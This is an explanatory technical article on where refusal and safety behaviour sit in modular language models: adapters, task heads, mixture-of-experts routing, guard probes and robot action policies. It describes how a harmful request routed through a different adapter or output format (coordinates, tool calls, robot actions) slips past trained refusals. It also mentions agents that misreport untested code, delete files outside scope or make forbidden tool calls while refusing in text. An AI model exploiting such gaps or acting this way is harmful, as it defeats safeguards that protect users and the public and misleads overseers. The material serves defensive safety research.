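# Where safety behaviour is stored in modular language models: adapters, task heads and mixture-of-experts routing

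## Separate parameters for separate tasks

In a modular language model, some of the parameters run only for certain inputs. These parameters are grouped into modules, which can be small add-ons each trained for one task, output layers that each produce one kind of output, or parallel sub-networks that divide the text between them. Modules let developers add a skill without retraining the rest of the model, and they can reduce the computation each input needs.

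Safety behaviour fits awkwardly into this scheme. It is whatever a model has been trained to do or not do regardless of the task, such as declining to help with a crime. A model that translates, writes code and summarises meetings needs this behaviour in all three tasks, so no task's module is the obvious place to store it. It could be stored in the weights that every task shares, in a copy inside each module, in one module that always runs, or outside the model, for instance in a filter that checks requests and answers. What each option involves depends on how the modules work and how the system chooses which ones to run.

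### Catastrophic forgetting and parameter isolation

The main reason for giving tasks separate parameters is catastrophic forgetting. An ordinary neural network stores everything it has learned in one set of weights, and training on a new task moves those weights away from the values that suited the old one. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task* (Serrà, Surís and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple case in which a network learns one task, trains on a second, and can then no longer perform the first.

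Large language models are still prone to losing abilities when trained on new tasks. In *CaLLM*, Celik, Vettoruzzo and Vanschoren (2026) trained a single add-on for Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on eight tasks in a row. On one of them, a stance-detection task, accuracy was 62% for the untouched model and 3% after the whole sequence. That is worse than guessing among a handful of labels, which suggests that the model had stopped answering in the expected form. Celik and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes much of this degradation to disrupted alignment with the task, with the knowledge still present.

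Some remedies for forgetting keep all tasks in the same weights. Developers can mix old training data with the new, or slow down learning on the weights that matter most for earlier tasks, as Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) proposed in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. Parameter isolation goes further by assigning certain parts of a model exclusively to specific tasks, so that later training does not change them (Zeng, Li and Ayesh, 2025, *Neural Networks Remember More*).

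*Progressive Neural Networks* (Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2016) described an early version, which added a new network, or "column", for each task and froze the earlier columns. Connections from the earlier columns let the new one reuse what they had learned. Freezing meant old skills could not degrade, but the number of parameters grew with every task, and someone had to name the task to choose a column.

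In *PackNet*, Mallya and Lazebnik (2017) trained one network of nearly fixed size on several tasks. After training on a task, they set the smallest 50% or 75% of its weights to zero, briefly retrained the rest and froze them. They then trained the freed weights on the next task, storing a mask that recorded which weights each task uses. A network holding four image-classification tasks took up 595 MB, compared with 2,173 MB for four separate networks.

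PackNet uses a fixed rule to choose which weights to keep, whereas Serrà and colleagues had the network learn the masks. Each task has an almost binary mask over the units of every layer, and units that earlier tasks depend on change little or not at all during later training. On sequences of eight image datasets, this reduced forgetting by 45 to 80% compared with other methods of the time.

But a network of fixed size eventually runs out of free capacity. *AdaHAT* (2026) reports that hard-attention methods do well until a long run of tasks has used up that capacity, then degrade drastically. Its remedy allows small, controlled updates to the weights of old tasks, which gives up strict isolation. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) names two general difficulties with using one expert per task: storage grows with each task, and something must select the right expert when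 the trained model is in use.

### Adapters, heads and experts

Low-rank adapters ease the storage problem. Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced them in *LoRA* (2021), whose title stands for low-rank adaptation. The method freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small update to them:

W′ = W + BA

Here W is a weight matrix of the base model, the shared network to which modules attach. If W has m rows and n columns, B is an m × r matrix and A is an r × n matrix, where the rank r is a small number that the developer picks. The product BA has the same shape as W, but training adjusts only the r × (m + n) numbers in B and A.

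Llama 2 7B, a Meta model that *Latent-LoRA* (Rahimi Azghan, Gudur and colleagues, 2026) uses in its experiments, has an internal width of 4096. A square matrix of that width has 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 entries. At rank 8, the value that *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses, an adapter for that matrix has 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536 entries, one 256th as many. A model contains many such matrices, and developers usually adapt only some of them. For the larger Llama 2 13B, *Latent-LoRA* reports 6.55 million adapter parameters per task at rank 8 with two matrices adapted in each layer, about 0.05% of the model.

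An adapter can have a large effect with few parameters. In experiments by Celik and colleagues, one raised accuracy on science questions from 35% to 81%. Detaching an adapter restores the base model exactly, because W never changed. A developer can also add BA to W permanently, which takes no extra time at inference and makes it possible to merge several adapters into one set of weights.

A task head is the last layer or layers of a network, which turn its internal state into one kind of output. A language model's usual head gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A different head on the same network might give a class label or a number. *Privacy-preserving continual learning methods for medical image classification* describes the common "multi-headed" arrangement, in which each task has its own output units and all tasks share the rest of the network.

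A head receives only what the shared network passes to it, so training a head alone has limits. Mallya and Lazebnik trained a new head to recognise car models on top of a network trained on general photographs, and its error rate was 56.42%. When they retrained the whole network for the same task, the error rate fell to 13.97%.

A mixture of experts (MoE) differs from both in that the modules are part of the base model itself. Each MoE layer contains several parallel sub-networks, the experts, and a small router that scores them for every token and sends the token to the few that score highest. For a token with internal state x, the output of the layer is

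y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the experts i that the router selects for x,

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(x) is the weight that the router gives it. Suppose a layer has eight experts and the router selects the third and the fifth, with weights 0.7 and 0.3. Then y = 0.7 E₃(x) + 0.3 E₅(x), and the other six do no work on that token. The network can therefore hold far more parameters than it uses at any one moment. Some designs add a shared expert, which runs on every token whatever the router selects.

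Nobody assigns an expert to a task in the way that a developer assigns an adapter. Ordinarily the router and the experts learn together, and the selection happens afresh for every token in every MoE layer, so a single sentence can pass through a large number of experts. If some of them turn out to matter for refusing harmful requests, that is a result of training which researchers have to discover afterwards. (The vocabulary is not settled: Celik and colleagues, among others, also call a LoRA adapter an expert.)

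### Task identity

Separate parameters are useful only if something determines which of them to run. Serrà and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks that use the same photographs, one to tell birds from dogs and the other to tell brown animals from black ones. A picture of a brown dog could belong to either task, so the network needs the task's identifier as well as the picture.

*Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven et al., 2022) defines task-incremental learning as the setting where it is always clear which task the system must perform, including at test time. A developer can then use a separate output layer for each task, or even a separate network, which prevents forgetting entirely. Progressive networks and PackNet fit this setting. So does a company system that loads one adapter for the billing department and another for the legal department, because each request comes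 from a known department.

A general chat assistant is given no task label, so it must either infer the task from the input or work without choosing parameters by task. Rahimi Azghan and colleagues describe the main options for LoRA adapters. The simplest is to add all the adapters together, so every adapter acts on every input. Another is to train a gate for each adapter, a small network whose output turns that adapter up or down. Because gates are trained too, what they have learned can also be forgotten. GainLoRA, the leading method of this kind in their comparison, adds a second mechanism to protect the gates.

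The paper's own system, Latent-LoRA, avoids training a selector. After each task, it averages the token embeddings of the training texts, taken from the model's frozen first layer, and fits a statistical description (a mixture of Gaussian distributions) to them. For a new input, it computes how probable each known task is and blends the adapters in those proportions. The table gives results for T5-Large, an older Google language model, after it learned 15 language tasks in sequence. Forgetting is the average drop, in percentage points, from a task's best score to its final one.

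| Adapters and how they act at inference | Average score (%) | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter, trained on all tasks in turn | 8.64 | 48.41 |
| One per task (O-LoRA), all added up | 27.91 | 17.23 |
| One per task (GainLoRA), learned gates | 46.77 | 2.14 |
| One per task (Latent-LoRA), all added up | 33.30 | 12.94 |
| One per task (Latent-LoRA), weighted by probable task | 48.60 | 0.01 |

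The systems in the last two rows both use the compact adapters of Latent-LoRA, train them with the same penalty on overlap between tasks, and freeze each adapter once its task is over. Forgetting is nearly 13 points in one and almost zero in the other because the two systems combine the adapters differently when answering.

Celik and colleagues select a single adapter instead of blending several. Their system runs a batch of inputs through the base model with all adapters switched off, averages the resulting internal states, and compares the average with a stored prototype for each adapter. If the nearest prototype is close enough, the system uses its adapter. During training, the system gives a batch far from every prototype a new adapter or, when the pool is full, reassigns the least-used one to it. With room for eight adapters, the eight tasks stayed in separate adapters and scores on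 earlier tasks did not fall. With room for four, unrelated tasks ended up in the same adapter and scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. With room for two, they fell by 0.25.

Sharing did less harm when small batches from all the tasks arrived interleaved. Four adapters then did slightly better than eight (0.42 against 0.39), although these were single runs. A more serious limitation is that each batch came from only one task, and a routing call typically covered about 20 prompts. An assistant would have to recognise the task from one message by one user, which is harder than recognising it from 20 examples.

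Rahimi Azghan and colleagues route each input individually, but they concede that tasks with very similar texts, such as sentiment analysis in two domains, may be hard to tell apart. Other methods need no routing. Zeng and colleagues train one module per task and then add all the modules into the base model. Singh, Zaki and colleagues (2026), in *Making LoRA Identifiable*, keep a single adapter and merge each new task into it. This keeps storage constant, but old and new tasks share parameters again.

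Giving each task its own parameters therefore doesn't guarantee that other tasks won't affect its predictions. The clearest measurement comes from image classification. Heidari, Veasey and Tepper (2026), in *The Geometry Is the Memory*, split CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, into 20 tasks with a frozen adapter for each. When the system combined the three adapters its router ranked most likely, it classified 88.55% of the images correctly. With the same adapters, accuracy was 96.90% when the researchers supplied the true task and used only its adapter, at full strength. On ImageNet-R, a dataset of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, accuracy was 73.33% with the combined adapters and 86.15% with the true task's adapter. The router ranked the true task first for 69.7% of those images.

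Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that wrong selection does not explain the whole gap, because one condition also blends three adapters while the other uses only one. They also found that a router that identified tasks better did not always classify better. Their explanation of how performance on an old task can drop even though its adapter is unchanged applies well beyond images. A new task adds another adapter to choose from, and it can shift the statistics the system uses to compare the older tasks. An input that used to reach the right adapter may then go to a different one.

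The learned router in an MoE model is vulnerable to the same problem. Further training can change which experts it selects for a given input, which is called routing drift. Celik and colleagues consider methods with learned routers highly susceptible to it. Even if an expert's weights stay the same, the router may stop selecting it for inputs it used to help answer.

### Refusal and what it leaves out

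The continual-learning studies above judge whether a model remembers a task by its accuracy or by the overlap between its text and a reference answer. Those scores do not show whether the model still declines harmful requests. Safety studies use other measures, mostly of refusal.

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The attack success rate is the share it complies with, whether the requests are open or disguised, for example as part of a story or in an unusual encoding. The two need not add up to 100%. If a model receives 200 harmful requests, declines 170, complies with 24 and answers the other six with gibberish, its refusal rate is 85% and its attack success rate is 12%. Both rates also depend on how the answers are classified. A judge that searches for stock phrases will count "I'm sorry, but" as a refusal even if instructions follow it, while a human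 reader or a second language model might not. This makes figures from studies with different judges hard to compare.

Over-refusal is declining harmless requests, such as a question about how to shoot a good portrait. A model that declined every request would have a refusal rate of 100% and an attack success rate of zero, but it would be useless. To show that a method that raises the refusal rate is an improvement, researchers also need to measure over-refusal, and preferably ordinary task performance.

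All of these measures omit much of safety behaviour, including honesty and staying within authorised scope. A model can invent a reference, or report that a program passed tests that the model never ran, while complying with an innocent request. A software agent told to tidy one folder may delete files in another, or use a password it happened to find, without receiving any harmful request. A model needs honesty and respect for scope in every task, just as it needs refusal, and an adapter could weaken either of them without changing the refusal rate. There is also little reason to assume that they depend on the same weights or experts as refusal.

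## The argument that safety cannot sit in one task's module

The argument that parameter isolation cannot work for safety behaviour runs as follows:

1. Parameter isolation protects a skill by leaving its parameters alone and running them when an input for that task arrives.
2. Each input runs only some of the modules.
3. Requests that a model should refuse arise under every task.
4. A module that runs for only some inputs therefore cannot hold safety for all of them.
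5. Safety behaviour must therefore sit in the shared weights, in a copy inside every module, in one module that always runs, or outside the model.

Steps 1 to 3 are premises, and steps 4 and 5 are conclusions. The argument mostly holds, but step 3 is too strong and step 4 needs a qualification.

### What isolation protects

Step 1 works for ordinary skills because developers judge a skill on its own task. A translation module is intact if it still translates well when the system runs it, and its effect on a cooking question doesn't matter. Safety behaviour has to hold during every task. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, express this as a constraint on a model that learns several domains in a row. If θ₀ stands for the model's parameters at the start and θₜ for its parameters after domain t, training should improve performance in each domain while keeping

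S(θₜ) ≥ (1 − ε) S(θ₀) for every t,

where S is a safety score and ε is a small tolerance. With a starting score of 91.4 and a tolerance of 5%, the score may never fall below 86.8.

A method can keep tasks from interfering with one another and still violate this constraint. O-LoRA trains each new adapter in directions orthogonal (at right angles) to those of earlier adapters, which protects earlier tasks but includes nothing to protect a behaviour that all tasks need. Guo and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on medicine, law and code in turn. Its safety score, which averages refusal, truthfulness and freedom from bias, fell from 91.4 to 43.6 with ordinary adapter training and to 48.7 with O-LoRA. The final score was 85.2 with SafeAnchor, which steers training away from the directions that matter most for safety.

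Step 2 holds for most modular systems, but not for those that add all their adapters together. A safety adapter in such a system would always run, so the argument would not apply to it. The drawback is interference between tasks, which Rahimi Azghan and colleagues measured.

### Whether harmful requests arise under every task

Harm can come from the material a user supplies, even when the task is routine. *Cross-Task Defense* (Fu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) paired harmful documents with five everyday language tasks, including summarising, translating and correcting capital letters. Before safety training, Llama 2 7B summarised a guide to breaking into a building. A system that picks modules by task would probably have sent that request to its summarising module.

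The task is easy to detect. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B to identify which of five tasks a prompt belonged to. Accuracy was 80% at the first layer and 99% by the sixth. Much of this accuracy comes from fixed phrases in the prompts, such as an instruction to translate the following sentence. A router in a real product would receive similar phrases.

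It is less clear which of these requests a model should refuse. Fu and colleagues count any processing of a harmful document as a failure, even correcting its capitalization. Maskey and colleagues treat translating a question about making chlorine gas as legitimate work, so they count a refusal as an error. Neither policy suits every product. A content moderator may need the translation, while there may be good reason for a public chatbot to refuse to process a whole harmful manual.

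Part of safety behaviour may therefore depend on the task. In the same study, removing a single direction from the model's internal states cut its refusal of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. Mistaken refusals followed directions that differed from task to task. This suggests that the model has a shared mechanism for refusing, and that developers might correct its mistaken refusals separately for each task. But the harmful requests were mainly direct instructions and requests to rephrase something harmful, because the study classed the other four tasks as benign. The results are therefore weak evidence that one mechanism controls refusal in every task.

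A more direct objection to step 3 is that some rules belong to one domain. A limit on the doses a model may recommend is a medical rule, and a developer could reasonably train and test it in the medical adapter. Developers can also divide safety training into parts, as *Safe-FCL* (2026) does with four successive tasks: digital security, privacy, deception, and physical and public safety.

However, that division is by kind of harm, while adapters usually correspond to kinds of work. A user could violate someone's privacy by requesting a summary of stolen records or a program that matches names to addresses. Even the dosing rule can matter outside the medical adapter, for example when a user asks the coding adapter for a dose calculator. So step 3 is false of some rules, but the argument still works with the weaker premise that some requests a model should refuse arrive under more than one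 module. The conclusion then follows for those requests.

### Sending harmful requests to a safety module

A router could switch on a safety module only for harmful requests. The module would then cover every input that needs it without running on all inputs, which seems to contradict step 4. But any request might be harmful, so the system needs a detector that checks every request, and part of the safety behaviour now sits in that detector.

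*CLEAR* (2026) takes this approach with a safety adapter whose strength depends on the input. In simplified form, a layer computes

h′ = (W + g(x) BA) h,

where h is the internal state entering the layer, BA is the safety adapter's update and g(x) is a gate computed from the input x. An adapter that is always fully on would apply the same update to harmless prompts, which can make the model less useful. With the gate, the adapter can stay nearly off for those prompts, but the system still has to compute g(x) every time.

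The detector also limits how safe the system can be. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, and that the detector flags 95% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones. The safety module then receives 95 harmful requests and 1,998 harmless ones. The other five harmful requests bypass it, so they depend on whatever safety the rest of the model has. Since about 95% of the requests the module receives are harmless, it cannot simply refuse everything.

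A single safety module must run on every input, and it must also have learned to refuse under every task. Fu and colleagues trained adapters to refuse harmful documents in one task and tested each adapter on the other four. With 500 refusal examples, Llama 2 7B still processed 38.0% of the harmful documents in the other tasks when trained on summarising, and between 54.3% and 62.3% when trained on a different task. Increasing the number of examples to 2,000 made the result worse for four of the five training tasks. The model is old and small, so the exact percentages may not apply to current systems.

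Changing the form of the answer can have a similar effect. *SG-Bench* (Mou, Zhang and Ye, 2024) gave 13 models the same 1,442 harmful requests in several forms. The models either responded to the request, chose between a harmful and a harmless answer, or judged whether an answer was safe. Most did worse at choosing and judging than at responding. Some of those errors could reflect difficulty with the format rather than a willingness to help, but refusing harmful requests in open conversation does not guarantee safe behaviour in other tasks.

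### One request and three adapters

To compare the four places in step 5, take a base model with separate adapters for cooking, chemistry and coding, where the system loads one adapter for each request. A user who wants to make a toxic gas from household products asks in three ways: for a recipe, for the solution to a chemistry exercise, and for a program that calculates how much of each product to buy. If only the chemistry adapter has learned to refuse such requests, the user can get the information through either of the other two.

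**Shared weights.** All three requests pass through the base model, so refusal stored there could in principle cover them all. Freezing the base model's weights W does not guarantee this, because the running network uses W + BA. In a much simplified example, the system refuses whenever an internal score is above zero. For the recipe request, the frozen weights contribute +2.0 and the cooking adapter contributes −2.5, so the score is −0.5 and the system answers even though W has not changed. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) likewise describes missing refusal after domain training as a property of the combined model, not a loss from the base model.

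One option is to train every adapter to refuse dangerous requests in its own setting. The cooking adapter is trained on dangerous recipes, and the coding adapter on dangerous programs. This directly addresses the different forms a request can take, and *LoRI* (2025) treats preserving the base model's safety as a requirement for every new adapter. But a single adapter without safety training can leave a gap. If someone later adds such an adapter for gardening, the user can ask for the gas as a pest treatment. A change in policy would also mean retraining every adapter. *You Snooze, You Lose* notes that developers often lack good safety data, or no longer have access to the domain data they would need for retraining. Including safety examples also does not reliably preserve safety through further fine-tuning, according to *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026).

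The system could instead attach a safety adapter that always runs alongside whichever task adapter it loads. Developers then have one component to test and update. If the safety adapter adds 1.5 to the score in the simplified example, the recipe request now scores +1.0 and the system refuses it. But if the coding adapter contributes −4.0 to the score for the program request, the total is −0.5 and the system writes the program. The safety adapter ran both times, so whether it works depends on the task adapter loaded with it. In a mixture-of-experts model, the output of a shared expert would likewise combine with that of the routed experts.

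A separate filter outside the model can read the request, the answer or both. Changing an adapter does not change the filter, so loading the cooking adapter does not reduce the filter's ability to recognise the recipe. But the filter must recognise the same danger in a recipe, a chemical equation and a program that never names the gas. Filters also add delay and complexity, as *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out. And someone who obtains the model's weights can run the model without the filter.

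These places are not strictly separate, since the safety adapter becomes part of the shared weights if a developer permanently adds it to W. A system can also use several at once, for example by training each adapter to refuse harmful requests and adding a filter for those the adapters miss. Step 5 requires only that something capable of producing a safe response be active for each harmful request.

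### Safety as one more domain

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) start from the opposite position in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*. They note that continual-learning methods already keep medical, legal and financial knowledge in separate adapters, and argue by analogy that "safety can be treated as another domain". They trained safety adapters for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and reported large falls in attack success, with little loss of general ability in most tests. They attribute this to the safety update being nearly orthogonal to the main directions of the base model's weights.

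There is good reason to treat safety training like other training. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) models safety as a second task that a network learns after a base task, and Sun and colleagues treat it as a later training stage that can damage earlier abilities. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), Alssum, Itani and colleagues instead treat safety as the earlier task and attribute its loss during fine-tuning to catastrophic forgetting. They adapted several continual-learning methods to preserve it, and these consistently gave lower attack success rates than standard fine-tuning. The analogy with an earlier task is therefore useful, but the most successful method, DER, rehearses stored examples from earlier training rather than keeping safety in separate parameters.

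The analogy is weaker at inference time. A legal adapter can stay off while a user asks about cooking, but the safety adapter in Mou and colleagues' experiments applies to every request. It is therefore a module that always runs, which step 5 allows. Safety would be a domain in the same sense as law only if harmful requests formed a category that a router could recognise and handle separately. The toxic-gas requests do not fit easily into such a category, because each also looks like an ordinary request about cooking, chemistry or code.

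Even an adapter that always runs needs more than orthogonality to the base weights. With a task adapter attached, each adapted layer uses

W + BₛAₛ + BₜAₜ,

where s marks the safety adapter and t the task adapter. Mou and colleagues compared the safety update with W, and they compared updates for finance and code with W too. They did not compare the safety update with the finance or code update. Two directions can each be at right angles to a third and still oppose each other, just as east and west are both at right angles to up. A coding adapter could therefore cancel the safety adapter even if both were orthogonal to W. Orthogonality between the two adapters would help, but Guo and colleagues warn that indirect effects through later, non-linear computations could still weaken safety.

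Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, give two conditions for a separate safety region in a model's weights. Training that makes a model safer or more harmful should mainly change that region. Training on unrelated tasks should barely change it, and any change it does make there should not affect safety. Across five Llama and Qwen models, they found no linear subspace that isolated safety. This makes it risky to assume that an unrelated task adapter will not affect safety. It does not refute the orthogonality that Mou and colleagues measured, because the two studies examined different kinds of update and made different comparisons. The view that safety can be one more domain would be much stronger if a safety adapter, trained once and always active, kept the model refusing harmful requests when combined with task adapters that were not part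 of its training.

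## Task heads and outputs that are not text

An adapter changes the computation inside the shared network. A task head changes the form of the result, which causes a different problem for safety behaviour, because developers mostly train refusal as text. Suppose that one network F feeds a language head L, an action head A for a robot arm and a guard head G that estimates whether a request is harmful:

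h = F(x), text = L(h), action = A(h), risk = G(h)

Here x is the input and h is the shared internal state. When a chat model declines a request, L outputs the refusal as a string of tokens. Safety training shaped F and L so that harmful requests lead to refusals, but it did not change A, which a developer may have added later.

Some heads have no output that means refusal. A head that sorts customer messages into billing, technical and sales gives three probabilities that add up to one, so even a request for a bomb recipe gets a label. A developer could add a fourth label for declining, but would then have to train the head to use it. A scoring head always returns a number, and an embedding head always returns a vector (a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, for use in search). A head that controls a robot arm does have a suitable output, because it can command the arm not to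 move.

Even if h still represents that a request is harmful, a given head may not act on that information. If h has lost the information, retraining the head alone will not bring it back. There is little published evidence on label, score or embedding heads. The available measurements mainly concern image coordinates, tool calls and robot actions.

### One language head, several kinds of output

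The best-controlled comparison uses models that keep their language head but write coordinates instead of an answer in words. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) gave five models 15,401 harmful requests about images, each in two forms, one asking for a text answer and the other for a point or box marking the answer on the image. One request was for the object that would roll off a conveyor belt and injure someone. On average, the refusal rate for direct harm fell from 62.9% with text answers to 19.4% with coordinates. It fell from 75.9% to 16.7% for social bias and from 43.8% to 12.7% for robot safety. The models could have written a refusal instead of coordinates, so the lack of a suitable output does not explain the drop.

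The internal evidence is mixed. In one of the models, VisionReasoner-7B, harmful requests produced internal states closer to those of harmless prompts when they asked for a box than when they asked for text. But the model's written reasoning argued for refusal on 64.5% of the social-bias requests, even though its final answer marked a target in over 99% of them. The comparison of internal states used a direction associated with refusal, and *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) argues that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. A weak refusal signal therefore doesn't show that the model failed to recognise the harm.

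Training on text refusals did not carry over to requests for bounding boxes. When Shayegani and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B only on text refusals, it refused at most 3% of harmful box requests, fewer than before training. When they fine-tuned it only on box refusals, it refused between 71% and 94% of them, and its text refusals also increased. The comparison is not quite even, because the box training set had 100 refusals and the text set had only 20. They also trained models to refuse with a written reason and a tiny placeholder box in the corner of the image, which gives software a valid output that marks nothing useful.

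A model can also decline in text while its action goes ahead. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models that could call tools such as a database of patient records. Even when the system prompt instructed the models to check that each action was authorised, they made a forbidden call but refused in their final text in 219 cases. About a third of the 13,533 runs with disallowed requests used that prompt, so such cases were a small minority. The researchers scored the text written after the last tool call, so in some of these cases the model may have acted first and declined afterwards.

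Refusal also drops sharply when a general model controls a robot. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models on five dangerous tasks, including putting a can of compressed air on a burner and pouring bleach and ammonia into one cup. The models refused 73% of requests for written instructions, but only 19% when they saw camera images and commanded a simulated robot's grippers. Six of them controlled a real robot in the same way and refused in 18% of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request but none of its trials on the real robot.

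The models often misidentified objects, which explains some of this. But in simulation, the refusal rate was still 18% when the models were given a list of the objects. In the 174 real runs where a model went along with the burner task, the transcripts contain no mention of pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models cited these hazards in text. The study had only five tasks with one wording each, so the exact rates could change with other tasks.

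### Robot policies with an action output

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction and produces robot movements. According to *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026), early VLAs predicted discrete action tokens, while recent ones use heads that produce continuous movements. Neither kind normally has an output for signalling a refusal to the user.

Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, tested whether the reason for a request affects what a vision-language-action model (VLA) does. They gave harmful reasons for five simulated kitchen tasks. In one, the robot was told to put cream cheese in a bowl because the user wanted a dog to fall ill. The wording either implied the harm, stated it as a fact or announced it outright. A VLA called π0.5 completed 95.4% to 96.6% of these tasks, compared with 97.1% when the reason was harmless.

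Another VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, failed all 560 runs that had a reason attached. It failed even when the reason was harmless, apparently because its training had never included the extra sentence. A safety test without harmless controls would have counted these failures as perfect refusal.

Karne and Balaji also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal states, to separate harmful from harmless instructions. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful instruction above a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing). AUROC was close to 1 for the vision-language models underlying the VLAs. After robot training, it was lower by 0.27 in OpenVLA-OFT and 0.20 in π0.5 for implied harm, and by 0.14 and 0.03 respectively for blunt harm.

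This suggests that robot training damages the representation of harm in h, at least for subtle requests. The evidence is not conclusive, because the information may still be present in a form that a simple probe cannot read. A classifier that only counted words in the instructions also scored at least 0.97, so the original probes may have relied partly on vocabulary. *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader loss of reasoning and image understanding during robot training. Its method limits this loss by writing the actions in ordinary language and training only LoRA adapters. That may preserve more of the original model, but language output did not guarantee refusal in the robot-control experiments with general models.

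Information can also survive in h without affecting the action. In *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) told OpenVLA not to do a particular task. It did the task in 95 of 120 simulated runs (79%) and stalled in the other 25. With plain instructions, it succeeded 78% of the time. A probe could detect the word "not" with 100% balanced accuracy at layer 4 and 76% at layer 28. The developers had fine-tuned this version on only ten instructions, none of them negative, so this fine-tuning did not train it to obey prohibitions. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) similarly reports that robot policies often kept moving toward the original target object even though their internal states contained the new one.

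A lack of suitable training examples would explain much of this. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six robot policies an empty instruction, and every policy started moving in every episode. Five of them completed some task in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes. Jang and colleagues point out that robot training pairs every input with a demonstrated action, and that some developers delete the steps in which the robot stands still. The policies could output a command not to move, but nothing in their training showed when to use it.

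### Training the action output

Developers can supply those examples. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of tasks that need the same movements but differ in safety, such as inserting an object into a harmless slot or into a power socket. For the unsafe tasks, they generated refusal demonstrations, in which the robot approaches and then returns to its starting position. On a real arm, a policy trained only on safe tasks completed 39.6% of the unsafe ones. Adding refusal demonstrations to the training reduced this to 0.4%, while success on safe tasks went from 46.0% to 47.4%.

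In simulation, the remaining failures clustered in task pairs that look and sound alike, such as handing a baby a safe object or a dangerous one. The demonstrations came from the same kind of task pairs as the tests, so it is unclear how well the training works on unfamiliar hazards. Jang and colleagues had less success training a policy to hold still when the instruction named no task. The policy stopped completing tasks on such inputs, but only one of three training runs kept the arm reliably in place, and the policy still moved when asked to do something impossible.

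Refusing at the start does not guarantee stopping later. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, let an ordinary policy begin a prohibited task and then handed control to a policy trained to avoid it. Some of these policies finished the task anyway, and others dropped the object they were holding. Liu and colleagues' method, SAFI, trains the robot to stop moving its arm and keep its grip unchanged throughout the prohibited task, while it continues to imitate normal demonstrations of other tasks. The loss is the sum of the two errors:

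loss = error on the holding response + error on the permitted tasks

After the handover, the ordinary policy completed the prohibited task in 99.7% of runs and SAFI in 1.3%, with no recorded drops. A policy trained with a version of return-home training completed it in 11.6%. Without the second term, SAFI still suppressed the prohibited task but could not do any of the permitted ones. Holding still can also be unsafe, such as with a pan over a flame, and Liu and colleagues included only tasks where it worked.

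Each SAFI policy learns to avoid one task chosen in advance, which is much narrower than recognising harm in general. Training updates adapters in the language-model layers as well as the action head, so the result doesn't show that changing the head alone would be enough.

Another approach puts a limit on danger during reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error. SafeVLA, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, is the usual point of comparison. In simplified form, the aim is to

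maximise E[Σ rₜ] subject to E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d,

where rₜ is the reward for progress at step t, cₜ is a safety cost, for example for a collision, and d is the permitted average total. An average can hide rare accidents. If 99 episodes cost nothing and one costs 100, the average is only 1.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) criticises such methods for leaving some violations or making robots too cautious. Its method estimates the region in which the robot can still stay safe, pursues the task inside that region and switches to recovery near its edge. It reports an average 57% reduction in cumulative safety cost and a task success rate 0.13 higher than SafeVLA's. *VLSA* (2025) adds a constraint layer when the robot runs, without retraining the policy. Chen and colleagues note that this line of work mainly addresses unsafe movement, but a robot can also cause harm without colliding with anything, for example by handing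 a knife to a baby.

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that no training can make actions safe, because harm depends on what the user has authorised and the model's inputs do not contain that information. The argument is persuasive when an agent is told to delete a customer's records, since the same command may be allowed for one employee and forbidden for another. It is less persuasive when a robot is told to push a fork into a socket, since the danger is visible in the camera image.

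### Heads that detect harm

The guard head G uses the shared state h only to estimate whether the input is harmful. Other parts of the system handle refusal. The simplest guard head is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in h by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold.

Such a probe takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already computed h. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a probe that reads every layer takes 2Ld operations per token, for L layers of width d. The paper uses 46 layers of width 4096 for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, which gives about 377,000 operations per token. The model takes about 54 billion, at the usual estimate of two operations per parameter. With thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats, the probes resisted known jailbreaks about as well as separately fine-tuned classifiers.

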